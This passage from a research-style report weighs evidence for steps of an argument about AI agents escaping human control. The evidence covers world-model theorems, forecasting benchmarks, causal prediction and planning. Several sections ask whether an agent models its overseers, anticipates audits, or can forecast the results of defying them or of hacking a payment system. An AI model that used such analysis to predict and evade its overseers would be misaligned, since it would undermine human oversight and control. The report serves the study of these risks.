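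Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that see only an imperfect signal of the state and choose partly at random. The extension needs δ below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. Below that limit, the error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. For P = 0.5 and a hundred attempts at the transition, the bound gives a maximum error of about 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.12 for one with δ = 0.4. The paper also showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough, so the agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original statement requires.

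Yet this result applies even if all states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without any sign that it has done so. The agent can also succeed by moving almost at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually make all the required attempts. Only its first decision, between the two alternatives, requires any knowledge. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, an agent in such an environment could be optimal with no world model. This exception matters because people judge computer agents mostly by observable results.

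Other work is more useful for such agents. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, study partly observed environments (POMDPs) that can be restarted. They show that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of what it will observe, which is a weaker requirement than modeling the environment's true states. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that see only their own history and concludes that any information they have about the world must be in their memory.

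*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average and allows agents that choose at random. This is enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately when the agent observes the full state of its environment, but not when it observes only part of it, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observable behaviour. Even with partial observation, the memory of an agent that performs well must distinguish two histories if they lead to clearly different predictions on the tasks used to test it. Suppose an upload has silently failed in one case and succeeded in another, but the screen looks the same in both. If later tasks depend on the uploaded file, a successful agent must remember whatever clues distinguish the two cases. The result doesn't require this if no task depends on the file.

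Nayebi's analysis also helps with step 3, which needs predictions of what would happen *if the agent acted*. Under suitable assumptions, the recovered probabilities describe the effects of such an intervention, as well as which events usually follow which. They do not determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

### Networks that predict well without the underlying structure

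The theorems assume a competent agent. Experiments can show what networks learn, but researchers have to know the true structure of the environment to check whether a network has learned it. They therefore use small, artificial worlds such as street maps, board games and planetary orbits.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Each set of directions began with the start and destination, and the networks learned to predict the next turn. One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random routes. All three did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, meaning that the street existed, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of start and destination.

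Proposing legal moves is weak evidence that a program has a model of the world, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has a thousand rows and ends only when the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without using any information about the board, proposes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

They therefore devised a stricter test, which they call compression. If two routes to the same destination reach the same intersection, the same onward routes should be possible from there. A network with a coherent map would treat the two alike and score 1. The networks trained on the two sets of shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on random wanderings scored 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by that network's directions, they got streets with impossible orientations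 and flyovers that don't exist.

They also forced the networks to take detours by replacing some turns with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, it fell to 6 per cent. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes about half the time when three turns in four were detours.

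Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random wanderings. They averaged its internal activity over the times the taxi was at each intersection, which gave a characteristic pattern for each one. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

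A network may not use a pattern that researchers can read in it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a similar dispute over networks that play chess and Othello, where some researchers find a working representation of the board and others find only fragments. Beckmann and colleagues tested whether their network uses the pattern for the taxi's position by replacing it with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then gave the turn that would have been right from the substituted intersection. It never did so without the swap, and did so in 8 per cent of trials when they inserted patterns for random intersections.

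| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes with 1 per cent detours | Intersections reliably identified | Street connections recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 66 per cent | 12.7 per cent | 23.5 per cent |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 64 per cent | 17.1 per cent | 12.2 per cent |
| Random wanderings | 0.50 | 100 per cent | 99.6 per cent | 89.2 per cent |

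The first two columns of figures come from Vafa and colleagues and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues.

The network trained on random wanderings seems to have a good map, but Beckmann and colleagues found that it makes errors because it sometimes loses its place. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for the true position weakens late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. The pattern for a wrong intersection can then take over, and the network makes a turn that would be legal at that intersection but not at its true position. When the researchers artificially strengthened the correct signal, the network's success rate in their detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent and its compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains confirm the explanation, but they close only about a quarter of the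 gap to a perfect success rate and a third of the gap to a perfect compression score.

The networks trained on shortest routes are the more serious problem for step 2. They did a task of many steps extremely well, even on trips they had never seen. Yet Beckmann and colleagues found only poor traces of a map in them, along with a kind of compass that favours turns towards the destination. Evidently a network can give good directions without a good map when every trip is of a familiar kind.

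This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies only to systems that are competent at a wide class of goals. A network that goes wrong after a few detours lacks that competence. A high score on a long task is therefore weaker evidence of a world model than it looks, unless the test also includes interruptions and unfamiliar routes.

The variety of the training data seems to matter most. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast in another navigation task, where exploratory training led to map-like representations and goal-directed training led to brittle shortcuts. The training objective matters too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), networks that learned to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn ended up with a more consistent map on the Manhattan data. AI companies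 train their models on an enormous variety of text, which favours a world model. They then reward the models for completing tasks, which is closer to training on shortest routes. We can't tell from the small networks which influence is stronger in a large model.

### Kepler or Newton

A system can also have a correct model that is too shallow for new problems. Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, and his laws apply to much more than orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would have a model more like Kepler's or Newton's. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means that predictions account for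 all the variation in the data).

They then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet. Its predictions were poor, although a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have done this well, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. When they searched for the formula that best described the predictions, they got a different and nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In some, the force didn't depend on distance. The network behaved as if it had a separate rule of thumb for each set of data.

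*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were close in space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. A network given the previous 100 positions then learned the geometry of the ellipse, which could be read from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998. A network given only the last two positions learned the force instead, with an R² of about 0.999.

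So networks of this type can learn the deeper law, but they may not do so on their own. The Keplerian network also predicted future positions better than the Newtonian one, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only accurate prediction of familiar orbits will therefore favour the shallower Keplerian model. The argument depends on a model that carries over to situations far outside the training data, and Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian kind would.

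There is less evidence on large language models, and it is older. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible, and its compression score was only 0.21. Current models are much more capable and may be more consistent.

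These experiments suggest two explanations for why computer agents had trouble with hidden and changing facts on OSWorld 2.0. A change partway through a task resembles a detour. The agents may have learned good routines for familiar work but no general model of it, like the networks trained on shortest routes. Or they may have a good model but lose track of where they are in it after hundreds of actions, like the network trained on random wanderings. Benchmark scores can't distinguish between these explanations, so today's errors don't show that the agents lack a world model. The second kind of failure would be easier to repair, for example with better memory.

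### Does the model include the people who watch?

Even a perfect model of the theorem's environment might leave out the agent's overseers. The theorem covers only the states that an agent's goals refer to. For an agent that fills in spreadsheets, these are files, windows and web pages. A person in another building who reads a log of the agent's actions changes none of these, so the agent could complete every task without any information about that person. Nayebi writes that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals".

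Some computer tasks do involve people. An agent that negotiates a price by email needs to predict how the other side will reply, and a model trained on huge amounts of text has read a great deal about how people behave. The best models have quite possibly learned a lot about overseers in this way. But the theorem does not support this claim, which rests on Cotra's informal argument and on measurements of what models can predict.

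Oversight also breaks the theorem's assumptions. In the proof, the agent repeatedly returns to the same state and takes the same action, and the probabilities never change. But an agent can't return to an earlier state once its overseers have shut it down for good, and overseers who notice an odd action may watch more closely the next time. Even a very capable agent could also badly misjudge a rare transition, such as an audit that follows one action in a hundred.

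The agent may also not know what causes what. Suppose that whenever a server is overloaded, a warning appears on the screen at the same moment. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in this environment without knowing whether the overload causes the warning or the other way round. The agent needs to know this when somebody changes the system, for instance by moving the warning to a different program. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier shown that an agent must have a causal model to adapt to enough changes of this sort. An agent would need this causal knowledge to cope with overseers who revise their methods.

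The theorem can also be used against the argument for escape. If an agent needs an accurate model to be competent at long goals, it can't be reliably competent at those that depend on something it can't learn to model accurately. Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion for complex real-world environments in general, where they expect agents will need to learn some things on the spot. An agent whose plan depended on people's reactions would have to learn how those people react, and might have few chances to try.

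## How well can AI systems predict events and the effects of actions?

The best AI systems now forecast elections, prices and other public events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. Step 3 of the argument, however, requires a system to predict the effects of its own actions. Researchers have tested this much less, and the results are weaker. Models usually get the direction of an effect right but often misjudge its size.

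### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast is hard to judge. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance and the candidate loses, the forecast may still be a good one. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, often with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance to an interest rate cut, which happens, and a 30 per cent chance to a rail strike, which doesn't. The squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.065. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25.

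Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is:

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error, which disappears only when f equals q. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can reduce it. Nobody knows q for real events, so the score always mixes the forecaster's error with luck.

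Luck can affect forecasting scores considerably. *Superforecasters* are people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, and the company Good Judgment sells their forecasts. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that they scored 0.086 on 16 US Senate races in November 2026, while the betting site Polymarket scored 0.101 (lower is better). Those figures assumed that Mary Peltola would win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted. If she lost, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The result of that one race could therefore change either score by more than the original gap of 0.015 between them.

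### ForecastBench

In October 2025 it was still an open question how far AI forecasters were behind. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, contrasted two guesses about when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen 1 to 2. Their own benchmark, ForecastBench, sets AI systems beside superforecasters on two types of question:

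- *Dataset questions* come from a program that fills in templates with real statistics, such as share prices, economic indicators and records of armed conflict.
- *Market questions* come from forecasting and betting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. One example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

Less than a year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards anything irrelevant or outdated, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

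Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement, because many concern novel, one-off events. Forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up a lot of data and working out how often something usually happens, which suits language models. On a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

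Two forecasters can be statistically indistinguishable without being equally accurate, because a test may be too small to detect a real difference. The Forecasting Research Institute compared Cassi's system with the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one observed. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

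The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI forecasts, a method it admits becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December.

### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

Metaculus' *FutureEval* avoids this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus is a forecasting website where developers enter automated forecasters, or bots, in tournaments. A team of ten people with excellent records on the site, whom Metaculus calls Pro Forecasters, answers some of the same questions.

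*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analysed the spring 2026 season. The professionals and the bots both answered 99 scored questions, on subjects from petrol prices to stock market flotations. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and combined their forecasts, mostly by taking the median. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had the last hour and a half of that period and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

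For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. A score of 0 means they did equally well. The last column of this table converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals thought 80 per cent likely.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Bots' forecast where professionals gave 80 per cent |
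|---|---:|---:|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 71 per cent |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 73 per cent |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 67 per cent |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 65 per cent |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79 per cent |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80 per cent |

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported a clear win for the professionals, with a p-value of 0.00001. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear 93.5 per cent of the time. Working backward from the p-value gives a 95 per cent interval for the gap of roughly −6.5 to 6. Either team could still be slightly better, but a gap like the one in 2025 is very unlikely.

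Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot that summer, but the number of people in the top ten had fallen from nine in the spring to six. Combining forecasts helped the bots only up to a point. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten.

Better models and better software around them both seem to have contributed to the improvement. In the spring, Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned for longer did better in all eight cases. Metaculus also enters simple bots that search the news and answer a fixed prompt. The best of these placed second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as developers learned to build more elaborate systems.

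Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that a bot came third in spring 2026, behind two people. By 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches.

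Winning a contest is weak evidence of forecasting skill because the winner often gambled. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with a series of coin flips. A hidden fair coin decides in advance whether every flip will have a two-thirds chance of heads or a two-thirds chance of tails. Before the first flip, the right forecast for each is 50 per cent. Suppose one forecaster gives that answer, another bets on heads throughout, and a third bets on tails. Whichever side the hidden coin favours, the forecaster who bet on that side will probably win, and the one who gave the right probabilities will probably come second. Real questions can also share a hidden cause, as when a war affects oil prices, elections and travel.

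### Objections to the claim of parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and made few updates, although experiments had shown that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment also thinks many market questions are too easy, such as whether Lionel Messi scored more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, which anyone with a sports database can answer, whereas its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data.

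Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are fair criticisms of the benchmark. They apply much less to Metaculus, where the professionals forecast at the same time as the bots and can talk to one another. In July 2026, Good Judgment supported its position by citing the professionals' lead on Metaculus "by a large margin", but the spring results, published in September, showed that this lead had almost disappeared. The criticism that the questions are easy still applies, because the Metaculus questions also resolve within a few months.

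Comparing AI systems with an old human baseline favours the AI systems only if people have improved since or if the two groups answered questions of different difficulty. People may well have improved, because top forecasters now use AI for research. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that the mix of questions had almost no effect. But the same analysis shows how little human data there is. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one forecast per question, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026.

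A more serious problem is that forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market's price, already a good forecast, for each market question. Good Judgment pointed out that one model's predictions correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus found that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts were significantly worse than the market, and that none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

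Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price shown to forecasters, but the benchmark's scoring uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and slightly more accurate. The finding still applies to most systems when they are compared with that older price, since 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

ForecastBench also runs its own models with and without the market price. Its organisers now report scores on the Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives 50 to a forecaster who always answers "50 per cent". The models scored 68.1 with the price, less than the 70.9 they would have got by copying it, and just 51.5 without it. Index scores from different dates aren't comparable, because they depend on how hard the whole pool of questions is. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave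 the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions in the spring. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so copying those prices doesn't explain why Cassi's system did as well as they did. Copying matters more for step 3, because there is no betting market on how a particular manager will react to a particular email, and an agent would have to forecast the reaction without one. The score of 51.5 is probably too pessimistic a guide to how well it would do, since the models with that score lacked the search tools and other software of the competing systems.

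The *Financial Times* compared forecasts of US Federal Reserve decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market data. Before the rate cut of September 2025, the superforecasters put the chance at 100 per cent, while the AI system's estimate fell below 90 per cent before catching up. The superforecasters were right, but one decision can't show that their certainty was justified.

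On short-term questions about public events, AI systems probably match the best human forecasters but have not been shown to beat them. De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, changed his mind during 2026. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasting systems. He still thinks AI lacks the tacit knowledge people gain from experience, but he now considers judgement based on it less important for forecasting. People often rely on such judgement when analysis would take too long. An AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

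This advantage depends on a historical record. An agent doing something for the first time can look up frequencies only for similar cases. Forecasters have already struggled with unprecedented developments. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so within months. An agent trying to predict the AI systems its overseers would use next year would face the same difficulty.

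### Seeing an event and bringing it about

Forecasting contests mostly test predictions of what will happen, but an agent choosing between actions needs to know what would happen if it took each one. The records it learned from may be misleading about the effects of those actions.

Suppose a company has 100 angry customers and 100 calm ones. Its staff offer refunds mainly to the angry ones, so 80 angry customers and 20 calm ones get a refund. Refunds make customers in both groups less likely to leave. Among angry customers, 40 per cent of those who get a refund leave, compared with 60 per cent of those who don't. Among calm customers, the figures are 5 per cent and 10 per cent.

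If an agent gave every customer a refund, 40 angry customers and 5 calm ones would leave, compared with 60 angry and 10 calm if it gave nobody a refund. Refunds therefore help keep customers, but someone who looked only at the records might conclude that they drive customers away. In the records, 33 per cent of the 100 customers who got a refund left (32 angry and 1 calm), compared with 20 per cent of the 100 who got none (12 angry and 8 calm).

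| | Share who leave, in the company's records | Share who would leave if the agent treated everyone this way |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refund | 33 per cent | 22.5 per cent |
| No refund | 20 per cent | 35 per cent |

The first column contains the chance of B given that one observes A, written P(B | A). The second contains the chance of B if one brings A about, written P(B | do(A)). They differ because mood affects both who gets a refund and who leaves. With z for the customer's mood, the two formulas are:

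P(B | A) = Σ P(B | A, z) × P(z | A)

P(B | do(A)) = Σ P(B | A, z) × P(z)

In the first calculation, the refund is a clue to the customer's mood, so the formula uses the moods of customers who got one. In the second, the agent gives the refund regardless of mood, so the formula uses the moods of all customers. An agent that knows which customers are angry can do the second calculation, but one that overlooks mood will get the effect of its own action backwards.

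Alexander gives the example of a Democratic election win, which may make a bad economy the next year more likely because a bad economy helped the Democrats win. This doesn't tell us whether electing them harms the economy. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens or that someone takes an action, so we need to know which the forecaster means. Alexander suggests that an AI system could get closer to the causal answer by forecasting many combinations of the relevant conditions, such as whether the economy was already bad or the country was at war. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask of a person but few enough for a machine to forecast easily. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

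Even ordinary conditional questions have been harder for models. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. Experts at the institute told Alexander that in November 2026 AI systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but they wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. The institute is preparing a new test.

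Nobody can check most conditional forecasts. As *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) explains, a conditional forecast is a set of forecasts, one for each possible action. Events can confirm or refute only the forecast for the action someone takes. A model could therefore have a perfect record and still be badly wrong about the effects of actions it never takes. Its forecasts of what would happen if it defied its overseers are likely to be untested, and may be wrong unless it can work them out from similar cases.

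Researchers can estimate what would have happened without an action, but this introduces errors. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) asked models and twelve people to predict how five policy changes would affect a fact-checking system on the Chinese social network Weibo. It determined the right answers by projecting earlier trends with a statistical model and comparing the projection with what happened. A difference of up to 20 per cent counted as no change. An unrelated event in the same weeks could make a good forecast look wrong, and the test's 40 questions are based on only five policy changes, which is a very small sample.

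### Worlds that researchers can replay

A simulation avoids this problem because researchers can rerun it from the same point. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on simulated worlds. They paused each world, gave the models a written report on its state, and asked about its future. They then ran the world forward about 1,000 times with different random events. The share of runs in which something happened gave them its true chance, q, so they could measure the error of a forecast, f, as (f − q)², without the effect of luck.

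The test for conditions that the forecaster only observes used FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete. A model first answered a question, such as whether one civilisation would have more territory than another at a later turn. It was then given one fact about the intervening turns, for example that a civilisation had lost three cities, and answered again. When the fact changed the true chance by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But the size of the change was wrong, and on average the second forecasts were no closer to the truth than the first.

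The models' average squared error after the news was 0.119, or a typical error of about 34 percentage points. A forecaster who knew the true chance beforehand and ignored the news would have had a squared error of only 0.015, or about 12 points. Most of the models' error therefore came from misjudging where the game was heading rather than from how they handled the news. A simple rule based on how often similar events happened in other games beat every model.

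Lee and colleagues used Starsim, an epidemic simulator, to test how well models predict the effects of an action. They asked the models how many of 5,000 simulated people would catch a disease over the next 20 or 40 days if 25, 50 or 90 per cent of them were vaccinated. All 23 models in this comparison did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. Without vaccination, though, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the numbers in the report the models were given.

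The epidemic test gives some support to step 3, because the models roughly predicted the effect of an intervention. The test was easy in one respect, since the report gave the disease's parameters and the question stated how well the vaccine worked. An AI system trying to predict its overseers' behavior would not be given a similar list of parameters.

The models also overestimated the chance of rare events. Lee and colleagues asked them to forecast events in a city simulator, such as disasters, that had at most a 5 per cent chance of happening. The average true chance was 1.5 per cent, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 per cent. More capable models overestimated less. An agent that similarly overestimated the chance of an unlikely audit would be too cautious.

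Lee and colleagues found the opposite mistake when they asked models to forecast quantities far ahead. When a calibrated forecaster names a figure that the outcome has a 25 per cent chance of exceeding, the outcome should exceed it about a quarter of the time. In the game FreeCiv, outcomes exceeded the models' figures 56 per cent of the time at 150 turns ahead. For real measles outbreaks in the United States between 1928 and 1962, they did so 82 per cent of the time at 20 weeks ahead. Models evidently underestimate how far growth can go, in real epidemics as well as in games.

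These tests probably understate current models' forecasting ability. Lee and colleagues ran most of the models at their lowest reasoning settings. The models also saw only a written report, while the true chances depended on the complete state of the simulation, so no forecaster could have reached zero error in every case.

### Predicting the results of experiments

An AI system that does research has to decide which experiments to run. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict the results of experiments, including ones the models proposed and ran themselves. This is close to step 3, in which a model predicts the effect of an action on a computer.

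Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying the author of a passage or the breed of a dog. Half the proposals were meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it, so a forecaster could not simply expect improvement every time. The model that proposed a change also made it and trained the new program. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the old program and its score, and the change. For a program that classified text, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed adding a second classifier and averaging the two, which reduced the error from 0.432 to 0.361.

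| Model | Right direction | R² | Predicted size for each unit of actual change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82 per cent | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78 per cent | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76 per cent | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72 per cent | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 per cent | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Under a simple statistical assumption, a model that chose the idea it ranks highest would get a share of the best available gain equal to the square root of its R². Opus 5.5 has an R² of 0.49, out of a maximum of 1, so its share would be √0.49, or 70 per cent. Such a model can already help a research team avoid many wasted experiments, but the team still needs to run experiments.

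The last column shows that every model underestimated large changes. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, so anyone who tested it only on the first would have greatly overestimated its ability to predict. More reasoning helped the three strongest models, and Opus 5.5 improved from 0.35 at its lowest setting to 0.49 at its highest.

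Machine learning experiments should be relatively easy for these models to predict. The models have read a huge amount about the field, programs do exactly what their code specifies, and nobody in the experiment reacts to being predicted. Experiments on people are more relevant to step 3. Bansal and colleagues cite research finding that language models *overestimate* the size of effects in social science experiments. If the errors run in opposite directions in different fields, a planner can't correct for them unless it knows which direction applies to the case at hand.

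### The next screen and the agent's own success

The most direct test of step 3 for a computer agent would be to have it describe the next screen before each click. Most predictions would be easy, because a menu opens in the same place every time. Predictions would be more informative when the next screen depends on something the agent can't see, such as whether a colleague has locked a file. OSWorld and its successor don't measure this ability to predict, since an agent can do well on them with little foresight by checking the screen after every click. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on tasks where the first mistake can't be undone.

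The evidence on whether models can predict their own success is also thin. An agent weighing a risky plan has to estimate its chance of success, like the employee in Carlsmith's example who wonders whether to hack the payment system. An agent that overestimates its chances will attempt plans that fail, which its overseers may notice, while one that underestimates them will pass up plans that would have worked.

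One finding by Bansal and colleagues is encouraging for such an agent. Each of the three models that proposed changes also predicted the results of its own proposals, and none was noticeably more optimistic about these than about other models' ideas. The average difference was a hundredth of a standard deviation. But most of the results depended on the idea and hardly at all on which model carried it out. When two models each made the same 66 changes, 58 of the results were nearly identical. The test therefore showed more about whether the models favoured their own ideas than about whether they knew the limits of their own skill.

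In principle, much of a model's success should be predictable. On roughly two thirds of METR's tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed, so a forecaster who could recognise the two types would seldom be wrong about those tasks. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which closed on 30 November 2026, asked entrants to write programs that predict whether a given AI system will answer a given question correctly. It scores the predictions with the Brier score. The results will be a useful baseline for models' predictions about themselves, because a model with real insight into its own abilities ought to beat outsiders.

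## How well do AI systems make and carry out plans?

AI systems plan well when they know the rules, can check their progress and lose little if an attempt fails. They do much worse when results arrive late or when people try to mislead them. Step 4 of the argument therefore holds for much technical work, but the plans in step 5 are harder because their success depends on people who may resist.

### Planning as search

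In principle, a planner could list every possible sequence of actions, predict where each one leads and choose the best. With 10 options at each of 10 steps, there are 10^10, or 10 billion, sequences. A computer that checked a million per second would need just under three hours. For 20 steps it would need about three million years, since every extra step multiplies the work by ten.

Practical planners therefore skip almost all of the search. Some use a rule of thumb to discard sequences that start badly. Others split the problem at a good halfway point and search two stretches of five steps separately, so they check 2 × 10^5 = 200,000 short sequences instead of 10 billion long ones. A planner with a reliable recipe hardly needs to search. But these shortcuts require some knowledge of the problem, and a badly chosen halfway point can put the goal out of reach.

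Step 4 therefore doesn't follow automatically from steps 2 and 3. An agent with a perfect world model could predict where any given sequence leads, but it would still need a way to choose which of the 10 billion sequences to consider.

### Puzzles with complete rules

Researchers in automated planning use puzzles with formally specified objects, permitted actions, a starting state and a goal. If the goal is to get a package from Paris to London, a valid plan would be to load it onto a truck, drive there and unload it. A program can check whether any proposed plan works.

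PlanBench, a collection of such puzzles, supplied much of the early evidence that language models couldn't plan. Its block-stacking puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, yet early models could not solve them reliably. Some solved none when researchers replaced the meaningful names with random strings. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, solved about 97 per cent of the puzzles in four PlanBench sets, with or without the help of formal planning software. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still did much worse without that software.

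In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new and much harder puzzles, with up to 477 blocks. The language models had to write out each plan in one go, without running any code. Conventional planning programs had half an hour per puzzle. The best of these, Scorpion Maidu, had won a track of the field's most recent international competition.

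| Planner | Puzzles solved, out of 360 | Solved with names replaced by random strings |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. Language models can evidently write a long plan in advance and get every step right.

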